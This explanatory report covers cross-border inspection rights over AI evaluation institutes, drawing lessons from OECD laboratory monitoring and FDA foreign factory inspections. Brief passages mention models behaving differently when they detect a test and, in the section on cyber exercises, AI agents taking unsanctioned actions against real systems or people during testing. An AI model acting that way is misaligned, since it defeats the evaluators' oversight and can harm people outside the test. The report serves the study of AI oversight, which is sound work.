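# On-site audit and inspection rights over foreign AI evaluators

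## What auditing a foreign AI evaluator means

An AI evaluator is an organization that tests AI models and reports what they can do. Auditing a foreign evaluator means checking, on site or remotely, how an evaluator in another country reached its result. Inspectors in other fields have long crossed borders to examine chemical laboratories, drug factories, accounting firms and weapons sites, under agreements that set out what they may see. Government institutes for testing advanced AI have existed only since 2023, and states have hardly begun to settle who may check them.

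Suppose state A's national institute tests a new model and reports that it gives no meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The developer will also sell the model in state B, so B must either run its own weapons-risk test or accept A's result. Accepting it, which is called recognition, saves B scarce specialists and computing time, but it also means B relies on any mistake A made. The dangerous mistake is a wrong finding of "no uplift", because B would then take no precautions.

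### The model, the evaluator and the monitoring authority

B could inspect the model, the evaluator that tested it, or the monitoring authority, a national body that checks whether evaluators in its own country follow agreed rules.

Inspecting the model means that B's specialists test it again themselves and get a result that doesn't depend on A. They need the developer's cooperation, and an ordinary customer account may not be enough, because a model's refusals can hide what it can do. A repeat test also doesn't establish whether A is reliable. If the two results agree, both tests may share a flaw, and if they differ, B still has to find out which one was wrong.

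Inspecting the evaluator means looking at the people, methods and records behind the report. In a facility inspection, B's staff visit the testing site to see whether the work there follows the rules. In a study audit, they compare one finished report with the raw data to check which version of the model the testers used, how many runs they made, and whether the published figure comes from all of them.

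A system audit reviews a foreign monitoring authority's law, staff, procedures and work. When one authority supervises many testers, this takes less effort than inspecting each tester, because a single good review lets B accept reports from all of them. The OECD's scheme for chemical safety laboratories relies on system audits.

AI mostly lacks that supervisor. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, but not the United States or China. They found that in the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, the government carries out evaluations itself and developers take part by agreement. The body that might have supervised the testers therefore does the testing, and B has no separate authority to review. Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator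 accredit AI auditors, which is closer to the arrangement in other fields, but neither country has passed its bill.

This changes what an audit involves for B. Visiting a private laboratory is a commercial nuisance for its owner, but visiting a national institute means inspecting a foreign government office, some of whose work may be secret. *AI Safety Institutes*, an early overview on the OECD's AI policy site, noted that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may conduct certain national-security tests. Private firms add a further complication, because a right to inspect an institute would not automatically extend to the contractors whose work its findings rest on. For example, Schwab and colleagues record that the evaluation group METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk.

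### Who the evaluators are

The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biological misuse and chemical weapons. It is also charged with representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign request to inspect CAISSI would therefore go to an office already instructed to resist some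 kinds of foreign demand.

CAISI's access to models depends on developers' consent. When CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, NIST (2026) said that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for government testing of the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September. Without access to the framework, a partner state would find it hard to judge whether American testers follow it.

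B would also want to know how free the testers are to report bad news. An Associated Press story of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and a halt to publication of its reports. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the story feared that findings would be altered or muted, while others thought closer ties could bring prominence and money. B could not settle the question from test logs alone. It would need a system audit, which covers who appoints the staff, who pays them and who can hold back a report.

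The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has about eight times CAISI's budget, by the same account. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to access models before release. She writes that its testers found over a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let people use it to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were gone by the time OpenAI released the model. The institute has no statutory mandate. It tests what companies choose to submit and cannot order them to change a model.

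Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the jurisdictions they studied, and only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, through supervisory powers and fines under the EU's AI Act. Those powers apply to developers and give the Office no standing to inspect CAISSI or AISI.

All three of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and which the UK now coordinates. The other seven members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting in Seoul where members marked the completion of their first joint guidance. The network has no power over developers, and its guidance has no procedure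 for checking whether anyone follows it.

### How a weapons-risk test runs, and the records it leaves

Weapons-risk tests come in four broad kinds, and institutes often combine them. The simplest is a question set, in which software puts hundreds of questions to the model and a program, often a second language model, marks the answers. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI published in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its purpose as helping government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

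*Best Practice* (2026), the joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests of this kind. It advises testers to keep full logs of the model's answers and the marking model's judgements, along with the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. Before a final run, testers normally adjust prompts to draw out the model's best performance. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using two to five questions for exploration and 70–80% of the set for tuning, with 20–30% held back for the reported score. An auditor with dated logs could check whether testers used any of the held-back questions for tuning.

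An auditor checking a finding of "no uplift" would look for errors that lower the score. The guidance describes several. Testers may count refusals caused by safeguards as ignorance, or use a prompt that suits one model but not another. The company serving the model may be running a degraded copy. A model may also behave differently when its input suggests a test, even if its output never mentions one. Logs and settings would help an auditor check for the first three problems, but the fourth is hard for anyone to check.

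Expert probing is less uniform. Biologists, chemists or security specialists question the model at length, judge whether its help would matter to someone attempting real harm, and try to get past its safeguards. This produces transcripts, the experts' notes and scores, and a list of the methods that worked. The results depend heavily on how good the experts were and how long they had, so an auditor would want their qualifications and hours as well as their conclusions.

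A controlled uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a group with ordinary resources such as internet search. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If nine of twenty people succeed with the model and six of twenty without it, the estimated uplift is 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/20 + 0.30 × 0.70/20), or about 15 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −15 to +45 points. An institute could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from such a trial even though a large real effect remained possible. To judge the claim, B would need the recruitment and randomisation records, each participant's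 score, the marking sheets and the analysis plan the researchers wrote beforehand.

In a cyber exercise, the tester gives an AI agent a target inside an isolated practice network. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by itself. The records include every command, the network traffic, the software around the model and the amount of computing the agent was allowed, since an agent may fail with a small amount but succeed with more. The records also matter for safety at the site. Schwab and colleagues report that UK AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people during capability testing. A visiting inspector might reasonably ask how the practice network is isolated before asking about the scores.

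An inspector also needs rules to inspect against, and the shared rules cover little. The network's guidance leaves out red-teaming (adversarial probing of safeguards), expert assessment, agent tests, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. A weapons-risk finding depends mostly on these. Schwab and colleagues found uplift testing named only twice among 136 provisions on evaluation, in the EU's code of practice and in AISI's 2024 account of its methods. The United States may soon have its own guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

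B may be unable to get records even when they exist. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute for the country's industry department, ISED, proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and for developers. Only vetted recipients with a need to know would get weapons-related question sets. Others would get an account of how the testers built and validated the set, perhaps with synthetic examples. This is sensible for dangerous material, but it leaves the decision with the evaluator, and B could not check from a description whether the questions were hard enough.

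### The terms of an inspection right

Rights to inspect differ on a handful of terms, and a treaty that grants "access" may grant very little once these are filled in.

| Term | Narrow right | Broad right |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The host's authority leads and foreign inspectors attend (an observed inspection) | The visiting state's inspectors lead |
| Notice | Months, on an agreed calendar | Days or none, including visits prompted by a specific doubt (for-cause inspections) |
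| Choice of files | The host selects examples | Inspectors choose from a complete list, including abandoned tests |
| Interviews | Managers give a presentation | Inspectors question the staff who ran the test, in private |
| What leaves the site | Notes, after the host has reviewed them | Copies of logs and data |
| Refusal | No stated consequence | Loss of recognition or another fixed penalty |

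In AI audits, who chooses the files probably matters most. A test produces many runs, and an institute that picks its own examples can choose one with no visible problems. An inspector with the full list can ask about a configuration that scored higher but was left out of the report. Interviews matter for a similar reason, since the person who ran a test may remember a doubt that nobody wrote down.

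A factory inspection can be scheduled well in advance because the production line runs all year. But evaluators of frontier models report that developers give them days rather than weeks for testing, so a visit on a fixed calendar could easily miss every live test. B would then see records and equipment, and might have done nearly as well with a remote assessment, which is a check made through documents, video, screen sharing or access to data. How much B could establish with either method depends on its level of access, which can range from the finished report to the raw logs and the model itself.

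The hardest term to agree on is what inspectors may take off the site. The files could include questions about weapons, ways around a model's safeguards, classified methods and a company's trade secrets. Arms inspectors handle a comparable problem with managed access, in which the parties negotiate limits on what inspectors may see, so that secrets stay protected but the inspectors can still answer their question. An AI version might let B's specialists read the test questions on A's premises and take away only their conclusions. The developer would probably also need to consent, since the institute holds the model under an agreement with the company.

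As of December 2026, no published agreement gives one state a right to inspect another's AI evaluators. The network's members share guidance and some run tests together, but each institute can still decline a visit. Campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines want an international body with power to audit and certify compliance, but Schwab and colleagues found no such body in the rules of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Even a partner's access to the models is insecure, as the 2026 dispute over British access to American models showed. If A refuses an inspection, B cannot claim a breach. B can discount A's report, seek the developer's permission to test the model itself, or rely on the finding without checking it.

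## OECD Good Laboratory Practice monitoring

Chemical regulators have relied on laboratories in one another's countries for more than forty years. A government deciding whether to allow a pesticide, a medicine or an industrial chemical needs safety studies, such as feeding trials in rats, which are often run by laboratories abroad. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) that obliges governments to accept these foreign studies. In return, each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory, and inspectors from other countries visit to check how well it does so.

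OECD (2015) recounts that in the 1970s some governments discovered that testing laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies to regulators. In response, OECD countries drew up the principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which are rules for how laboratories run and record studies. A laboratory that follows them keeps enough records for an inspector to check a result long after the study has ended.

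### The duty to accept a study

OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) sets the basic obligation. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to OECD's test guidelines and the GLP principles, the other members must accept the data when they assess risks to people or the environment. This part of the decision is legally binding. The test guidelines contain more than 160 agreed methods, for example for measuring toxicity or how quickly a substance breaks down in soil.

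A government that accepts the data cannot ask the company to repeat the study. It can still interpret the results differently from other governments, and it can ask for further tests if it needs more information or the results conflict. Two countries may therefore accept the same rat study and reach opposite decisions about a pesticide.

A second Council act, from 1989, addresses how one government can know that a laboratory in another country has followed the rules, a question the 1981 decision left open. Its text appears in OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995). Each country must set up a programme of laboratory inspections and study audits, name a monitoring authority to run it, and recognise assurances from other countries' authorities. It must also have a way for another member to ask about a particular laboratory or study "where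 good reason exists". A third act, from 1997, opened the system to countries outside the OECD.

Acceptance is compulsory only if three conditions hold, which OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) sets out for regulators:

1. The study followed the test guidelines and the GLP principles.
2. The national monitoring programme had inspected the laboratory.
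3. OECD had successfully evaluated that programme.

If one of them fails, each regulator decides for itself whether to use the study.

According to OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, all 38 members and seven other countries take part, and the system saves around €309 million a year. The figure comes from a 2019 analysis described in OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. In April 2018, OECD surveyed governments and three industries (pesticides, biocides and industrial chemicals) and compared the present system with a hypothetical one in which every country had its own test methods and laboratory rules. From the answers, it estimated that a second country would refuse 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides, so companies would have to repeat those tests. The gross saving was €318 million, and running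 the programme cost a little over €8 million.

Pesticide tests that companies no longer repeat account for €207 million of the €309 million saving, roughly the cost of testing ten new active ingredients in full. The total is only as reliable as the estimates of how often countries would refuse foreign data, which nobody can observe. It also leaves out pharmaceuticals, sales lost to delay, and what governments save by sending fewer inspectors abroad. Common test methods probably produce much of the saving, so the €309 million does not measure the value of the inspections, though it does explain why chemical companies support the system.

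### What the rules cover

The 1981 decision defines GLP as a quality system for "the organisational process and the conditions" under which laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report studies. A laboratory must write a plan before each study begins and put one person, the study director, in charge of the whole study. It must have written procedures for routine work, and its quality assurance staff must take no part in the studies they check. It must also keep the raw data, the original records of what people observed and instruments measured.

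Passing a GLP inspection does not establish that a study's conclusion is right. The Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB) monitors laboratories in Ireland. Its manual, *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP)* (2023), states that inspectors are not concerned with a study's scientific design or with what its findings mean for health. Those questions belong to the regulator that receives the study. A laboratory could pass inspection by following every GLP rule in an experiment that had little chance of detecting the harm in question.

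For chemicals, the test guidelines fill much of this gap by fixing the method in advance. AI testers have no agreed method yet for most weapons-risk tests. B could use a GLP-style inspection to confirm that A's reported score matches the logs, but not to determine whether the questions were hard enough or whether the testers had drawn out everything the model could do.

### Inspections and study audits

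The laboratory's own quality assurance staff do the first checks, inspecting the work while the study is under way and comparing the final report with the raw data. They sign a statement listing the dates of their inspections, and the study director signs another on how far the study complied with GLP. The 2019 guidance warns regulators about weaker wording, such as a claim that a study was conducted "in the spirit of GLP".

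Most national monitoring authorities fully inspect each laboratory every two or three years, although some go only when a study sent to a regulator gives them a reason. Inspectors must not have a financial interest in the laboratory or in the company paying for the study. The European Union's *Directive 2004/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) reproduces OECD's instructions for these visits. The inspectors first meet managers and tell them which studies they have selected for audit. They ask for floor plans, staff CVs and lists of current and completed studies. Then they go through the building, interview technical staff, and check things such as the labels on chemicals, the calibration of instruments and the separation of animals in different studies.

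A study audit, the comparison of a report with the records behind it, has four purposes in OECD's definition:

- to determine whether the report gives the raw data accurately;
- to determine whether the testing followed the study plan and the laboratory's procedures;
- to obtain information that the report leaves out;
- to find any practice that would make the data less valid.

Suppose a report gives results for 50 rats. The auditor can look up how many animals arrived, how many the laboratory used, and how many it replaced or discarded. Staff should have recorded each measurement promptly and signed or initialled it. If someone later changed an entry, the original should still be legible, and the record should show who changed it, when and why. The same rule applies to electronic data. If six rats disappeared from the records shortly before the final analysis, the auditor can ask the study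 director why.

Under the 2019 guidance, an inspection of the premises without a study audit doesn't confirm the status of any study, and regulators should not accept a GLP claim based on it. The same would presumably apply to an AI institute, since B's inspectors could be impressed by A's staff and isolated networks without learning whether a given report was accurate.

The visit ends with a meeting about the inspectors' findings. In Ireland the laboratory then has about two weeks to comment in writing before INAB completes its report. Small faults lead to corrections and sometimes a return visit. For serious faults, the authority can remove the laboratory from its programme, go to court or recommend that regulators reject a study.

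Each authority circulates a yearly list of the laboratories it has inspected, with dates and results, which regulators in other countries can consult on a restricted website. If a laboratory is listed as "not in compliance", those regulators should reject the GLP claim on every study it has completed since its last successful inspection. Because inspections are two or three years apart, one failed inspection can affect a large number of finished studies.

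### OECD's evaluation of the national authority

This arrangement works only if the national inspectors are competent and willing to find fault. The OECD therefore evaluates each national programme, normally every ten years, by sending a team of two or three people from other countries' monitoring programmes. This evaluation is a system audit in the sense used here. The team reads the programme's documents and then accompanies its inspectors through a complete laboratory inspection, including the study audits.

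The visitors use the laboratory inspection to judge the inspectors. Their report describes how the programme works and how far it meets the 1989 act. The other countries' authorities discuss the report in OECD's working group on GLP and agree on conclusions and recommendations. National authorities then use the final version to decide how far to trust one another's programmes.

The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, a 2023 progress report, lists seven visits in 2022, to programmes in South Korea, Norway, the United States, India, Argentina, Japan and France, and seven more planned for 2023. The schedule was crowded because the OECD had postponed every visit due in 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic. Some countries need more than one visit. Japan, for example, divides the work among several authorities, and the 2022 team looked only at the one for pesticides, veterinary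 products and animal feed. A group led by New Zealand has started to train new evaluators.

One observed inspection in ten years is a small sample, and the host's inspectors know that foreign colleagues are watching. The visiting team could probably tell if the inspectors lacked training, skipped the raw data or had no power to enter a laboratory, but it would have little chance of catching a dishonest laboratory it did not visit. A ten-year interval would also be too long for AI, since no national AI institute has existed that long.

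### How a country gains recognition

Countries outside the OECD have to accept other countries' studies before anyone must accept theirs. The OECD calls this stage provisional adherence. The candidate uses it to set up its monitoring programme, attend the working group's meetings and training courses, and send observers to evaluations elsewhere. Once the programme is running, a team of three experts evaluates it. If the working group is satisfied, the OECD Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and duties as a member. Other countries must then accept studies that its laboratories complete on or after the date it signs a letter confirming its adherence.

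Moving from provisional to full adherence can take a long time. Thailand's parliament approved provisional adherence in 2010, according to Suksomboon, Lenaphan and Muenphon of the Thai monitoring authority. Thailand joined the system in full on 7 September 2020, according to the OECD.

OECD members have to pass the evaluation too. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*, which lists each country's status, shows seven members without a successful evaluation: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg. These seven must accept studies from evaluated countries, but those countries don't have to accept theirs. The list gives no reasons, and some of the seven may never have asked for an evaluation.

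| Status | Must accept others' studies | Others must accept its studies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD member, successfully evaluated | Yes | Yes | United Kingdom |
| OECD member, no successful evaluation | Yes | No | Chile |
| Non-member, full adherent | Yes | Yes | India |
| Non-member, provisional adherent | Yes | No | Thailand before September 2020 |
| Outside the system | No | No | China |

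Recognition also covers only the kinds of product in a country's programme. Argentina is a full adherent for industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries do not have to accept an Argentine study of a medicine.

No one can compel a candidate country to admit the evaluators. It admits them so that its laboratories can sell studies to companies that want to market their products across the OECD. A national AI institute has no such trade to gain. If country B recognised country A's tests, most of the benefit would go to the developer, which would avoid a second round of testing. A's government might not think that benefit justifies a foreign inspection of its own office.

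### When the checks fall short

OECD's public documents do not appear to name any country that lost recognition after an evaluation. The best-documented criticism of a national programme comes from a domestic auditor, the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2014, GAO's *Good Laboratory Practices* examined how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitored laboratories that test pesticides. It found that the EPA rarely used inspection results when it first decided whether to register a pesticide, though it sometimes used them when it re-examined one later. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration, which runs the other American GLP programme, did not regularly work together and may have been duplicating inspections.

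The EPA also inspected few laboratories. GAO counted between 51 and 80 a year from 2009 to 2013, and reported that the agency had difficulty choosing which ones to visit. The United States seems to have kept its place in the system despite these problems. OECD's list shows the EPA's programme as successfully evaluated, and it was among those that foreign teams visited in 2022. A country can apparently meet the 1989 act while inspecting few laboratories, since the act requires inspections but sets no minimum number.

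A more serious failure involved a laboratory that its own monitoring authority had approved. Liem (2025), in *EPA GLP Regulatory Update*, reported that the EPA had rejected 58 studies from the laboratory, which is in a country that belongs to the MAD system, because of numerous GLP deficiencies and falsified data. Six were toxicology studies and 52 dealt with product chemistry.

The duty to accept data covers only studies that comply with GLP, so it did not prevent the EPA from acting. But the laboratory had the approval that other regulators check, and a regulator that checked nothing else would have used its studies. Under the 2019 guidance, regulators should treat inconsistent results, unexpected variability or conflict with other scientific evidence as possible signs of a GLP problem, even if the laboratory is in good standing. B would likewise need a few specialists of its own who could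 recognise a suspicious AI test report, however good A's monitoring was.

### Asking for an inspection in another country

A regulator that becomes suspicious of a foreign study may ask for an audit, even if the laboratory passed its last inspection. It takes its doubts to the monitoring authority in its own country, which deals directly with its counterpart abroad. The regulator explains what it wants the audit to examine.

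OECD's *Requesting and Carrying Out Inspections and Study Audits in Another Country* (2000) sets out the procedure. Officials from eight countries began work on it in Berlin in September 1999, because more and more studies had parts in several countries. A laboratory in one country might run the main experiment and send tissue samples to another, where the local authority might not monitor the site at all. The document is advisory, and its recommendations are these:

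- The requesting country applies in writing and gives its reasons. It should do so only in exceptional circumstances.
- The host's monitoring authority normally leads the inspection. Inspectors from the requesting country may be present, and their own government pays their costs.
- The host pays for the inspection itself and cannot pass on the bill.
- The requesting country receives the report, in a language the two have agreed on, with protection for trade secrets.
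- If the host cannot fit the inspection into its programme, it can let the requesting country carry it out at that country's own expense.
- If the host refuses, regulators may reject studies from the laboratory concerned. The host's refusal also goes before the working group for discussion.

In the terms of the first section, this is an observed inspection for cause, with a penalty for refusal. The penalty applies to the laboratory's studies and doesn't affect the host's place in the system. A government that refuses breaks no binding rule, but a company whose product depends on the study has a strong reason to press it to change its mind. That pressure works only if B is prepared to do without the study. With AI, if B rejected A's report, it would have to run the test itself or delay a model that its own companies want to use, and the host might guess that B would do neither.

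A foreign authority's option of inspecting alone depends on the host country's consent and law. INAB's manual states that foreign monitoring authorities have no legal authority to carry out inspections in Ireland, and gives this as the reason INAB co-operates fully with their requests. INAB audits studies for foreign regulators that can justify the need, and it may invite foreign officials to take part. Irish law gives INAB's authorised inspectors the power to enter a laboratory, take samples, copy documents and interview staff. A visiting inspector has none of these powers and depends on the Irish inspector to use them. INAB doesn't normally enter against the management's will, but if a laboratory turns its inspectors away, INAB may remove it from the programme, and the laboratory then loses its recognised status.

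The European Union's rules for its own members go somewhat further. Under the 2004 directive, one member state's inspection results bind all the others. A state with sufficient reason to doubt a laboratory in another member state can request a study audit, possibly with a new inspection. If the two governments can't agree, they must give their reasons to the European Commission and the other members, and the Commission examines the dispute and takes measures. OECD's working group can only discuss a refusal. The AI institutes' network has neither arrangement. OECD's would probably be easier to copy, since few governments would let an outside body rule on access to a national-security office.

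### Japan's checks on studies from China

China does not belong to the MAD system, but its drug industry is growing quickly and its laboratories' studies now reach regulators everywhere. *Trends in good laboratory practice studies submitted for the marketing authorization* (Oku and Someya, 2025) describes how Japan's drug regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), handles these studies. Oku and Someya both work at the agency, and the OECD's contact list names Someya as director of the PMDA's GLP inspection office, so the paper is the agency's own account.

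Since the 2017 financial year, the PMDA has kept a database of every GLP study it receives. Oku and Someya examined all 5,772 studies submitted up to the end of financial year 2023, which supported 421 applications to market drugs and regenerative products. The median application contained nine studies, and the largest had 80. Of the total, 301 applications and 5,268 studies were for drugs with a new active molecule. For each study, they recorded the country of the main laboratory and the number of years between the study's completion and its submission to the PMDA. They left out the locations of subsidiary phases such as tissue examination.

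The United States and Canada together supplied the most studies, and Japan, continental Europe and the United Kingdom were the other main sources. Japan's share fell slightly over the period. Studies from China and Taiwan became noticeable in the last three years, and the PMDA expects more from China. The analysis covers the studies' origin and age but does not compare their quality, so it can't show whether Chinese studies deserve more suspicion than others.

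A third of the studies (33.4%) arrived more than ten years after completion, and 5.8% more than twenty years after. For studies from outside Japan the figures were 35.9% and 6.5%, partly because companies often apply in Japan long after they apply in the United States or Europe. By then the people who did the work may well have left, so an auditor has to rely on the archive. AI evaluators would face this problem much sooner, since a developer can withdraw a model within a year or two of its release, after which nobody could repeat the test.

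When a study comes from a country in the MAD system, the PMDA relies on that country's inspections. For a study from China, it accepts the data only after its own inspectors have checked the studies in the application. This product-based inspection takes place only after the company has applied to sell the drug. A laboratory that passes a routine Japanese inspection receives a certificate valid for three years, but a product-based inspection leads to no certificate, and the next drug from the same laboratory needs another inspection. Other MAD countries don't have to accept the result. According to the 2019 guidance, some regulators may reject a study from outside the system without any audit.

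The PMDA recently began allowing some of these inspections to be done remotely, a practice that drug regulators widely adopted during the pandemic. It does so only if the laboratory has passed an inspection by the PMDA or a MAD country's monitoring authority within the past three years. A Chinese laboratory that recently passed an inspection by a European authority could therefore qualify, even though the MAD rules do not require Japan to accept that inspection.

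Japan has no right under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system to enter a Chinese laboratory, but it doesn't need one when a company wants to use the laboratory's study to sell a drug in Japan. The company has to get the laboratory to co-operate or do without the study. If the PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, finds that a study did not comply with GLP, it excludes the study from the approval file, and the company may have to repeat it, delaying the drug's approval.

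## FDA inspections of foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends its own investigators to foreign factories that make drugs for American patients, to check that they meet American standards. It doesn't need an agreement like the OECD's to do this, and in most countries the local regulator's approval cannot replace an FDA visit. Europe is the main exception, since the FDA accepts many inspections by European authorities. In January 2024, the FDA had 2,763 foreign sites and 1,980 American ones to inspect, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). India had 592 of the foreign sites and China had 487.

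### Power over the product

If the owner of an American factory turns investigators away, the FDA can ask a court for a warrant. No American court can order a factory in India to admit them, so abroad the investigators depend on the owner's consent and on a visa from the host government. But the FDA controls whether the factory's drugs may enter the United States.

In 2012 Congress tied that control directly to inspections. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) quotes the rule, which makes a drug legally "adulterated" if the owner or operator of a factory or warehouse that handled it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Adulteration usually means contamination or poor manufacturing, but under this rule the FDA doesn't have to find anything wrong with the drug itself. American law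 also bans the sale of adulterated drugs.

An owner can break the rule without barring the door. The FDA gives these examples, among others:

- delaying an inspection by leaving the investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents;
- denying one by sending staff home and claiming that the factory isn't producing anything;
- limiting one by stopping production during the visit, or by deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over;
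- refusing entry by ignoring the investigator's calls when employees are clearly at work.

The FDA accepts reasonable explanations for delaying or limiting an inspection. For example, a factory can require investigators to wear protective clothing before they enter a sterile area, or take extra time to provide records that need translating. It can also withhold some material, including prices, financial data and some research data.

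The same rule applies when the FDA requests records remotely. *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, a news item from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, describes warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that had refused such requests.

At the border, the FDA relies on import alerts. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) explains that the agency uses these alerts to notify its staff and the public that it has enough evidence to detain a factory's products when they arrive. Officials don't have to test the shipment first. The importer can contest the detention, but the factory usually has to correct its problems, and often pass another inspection, before the FDA lifts the alert. The FDA sometimes exempts a drug that is in short supply, because patients might suffer more without it. Import alerts are therefore a weaker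 threat to a factory that makes a scarce drug than to one with many competitors.

### From notice to warning letter

The FDA inspects factories before it approves some new drugs, when it has a specific concern, and as routine surveillance of drugs already on sale. For routine visits, it ranks factories by a risk score based on the factory's record, its products and the time since its last inspection. Any factory that has gone five years without a surveillance inspection goes on the inspection list whatever its score. For fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020), the FDA had about 4,200 sites in its catalogue and enough staff for 1,500 surveillance inspections. It set aside 450 of those inspections for factories that were new or overdue.

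American law does not require the FDA to warn drug manufacturers before a routine inspection, and the agency usually gives American factories no warning. Foreign factories have generally had notice, up to 12 weeks according to GAO's 2019 testimony to Congress. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), a presentation by a deputy director of the FDA's drug inspectorate, attributes this to travel, visas, site access, and the need to have the right records and people there. An investigator who lives in the United States may need several months to get a visa and arrange a trip to India, while one posted to the FDA's office there can arrive at short notice.

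On arrival, the investigator shows credentials and a written notice of inspection. The visit can cover the building and equipment, raw materials, production, packaging, the laboratory and quality control. The investigator may take photographs, copy records and collect samples, and also questions staff. Questioning staff can reveal problems that the documents don't show. GAO describes a factory in China where an investigator questioned employees and learned that they had falsified documents for the inspection, including cleaning reports and production records for several products.

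Investigators from the United States have little time to follow up a discovery like that, because they usually visit several factories on one three-week trip. Eight of the twelve members of the FDA's specialist team for foreign inspections told GAO that they had little flexibility to stay longer.

At the end of the visit, the investigator gives the managers a list of observations on a document called Form 483. It sets out conditions that, in the investigator's judgement, may violate American law. The company can reply with a plan to correct them, normally within 15 working days. The investigator then writes a full report and recommends one of three classifications:

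- "no action indicated", when there are no significant deficiencies;
- "voluntary action indicated", when the company should correct deficiencies itself;
- "official action indicated", when deficiencies are serious enough to justify regulatory action.

Other FDA staff review the investigator's recommendation and may change it. From fiscal 2018 to 2020, they downgraded 137 (41%) of the 336 foreign inspections that investigators had recommended for official action, not counting inspections made only to approve a drug. The FDA's inspection office reviewed its own reclassifications of foreign inspections in 2019 and 2020 and found that 54% happened because the company had made or proposed adequate corrections, so the final classification partly reflects what the company promised after the investigator left. In another 23%, the evidence didn't connect the problem to drugs for the American market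 or to any harm to quality or patients.

If the serious classification stands, the FDA may send the company a warning letter, which describes the violations and threatens enforcement if the company doesn't correct them promptly. The FDA may also issue an import alert. The Indian government has no part in either decision.

### Trials of unannounced visits

Several investigators told GAO that announcing an inspection made it harder to see how a factory runs day to day. A company with 12 weeks' notice can repair equipment, coach its staff and, in the worst case, rewrite its records.

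In January 2014 the FDA began giving factories in India one business day's notice or less of inspections. FDA and State Department staff in the country could help with visa letters and hotel bookings. The FDA ended this trial in August 2015. It told GAO that the trial covered only one country and had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluation. It also said it needed to analyse the data before deciding what short notice meant for its own resources and for companies in India. It did, however, stop involving factories in investigators' travel arrangements. Because the FDA had no plan for measuring the effect of short notice, the trial is weak evidence for or against it.

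A second trial, which began in March 2022, had such a plan. The FDA intended to carry out about 250 inspections in India and China with no more than 72 hours' notice, and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024 it had started 114 in India, 94 of them unannounced, but only 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. According to GAO, FDA officials blamed pandemic travel restrictions, a new visa process, and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security.

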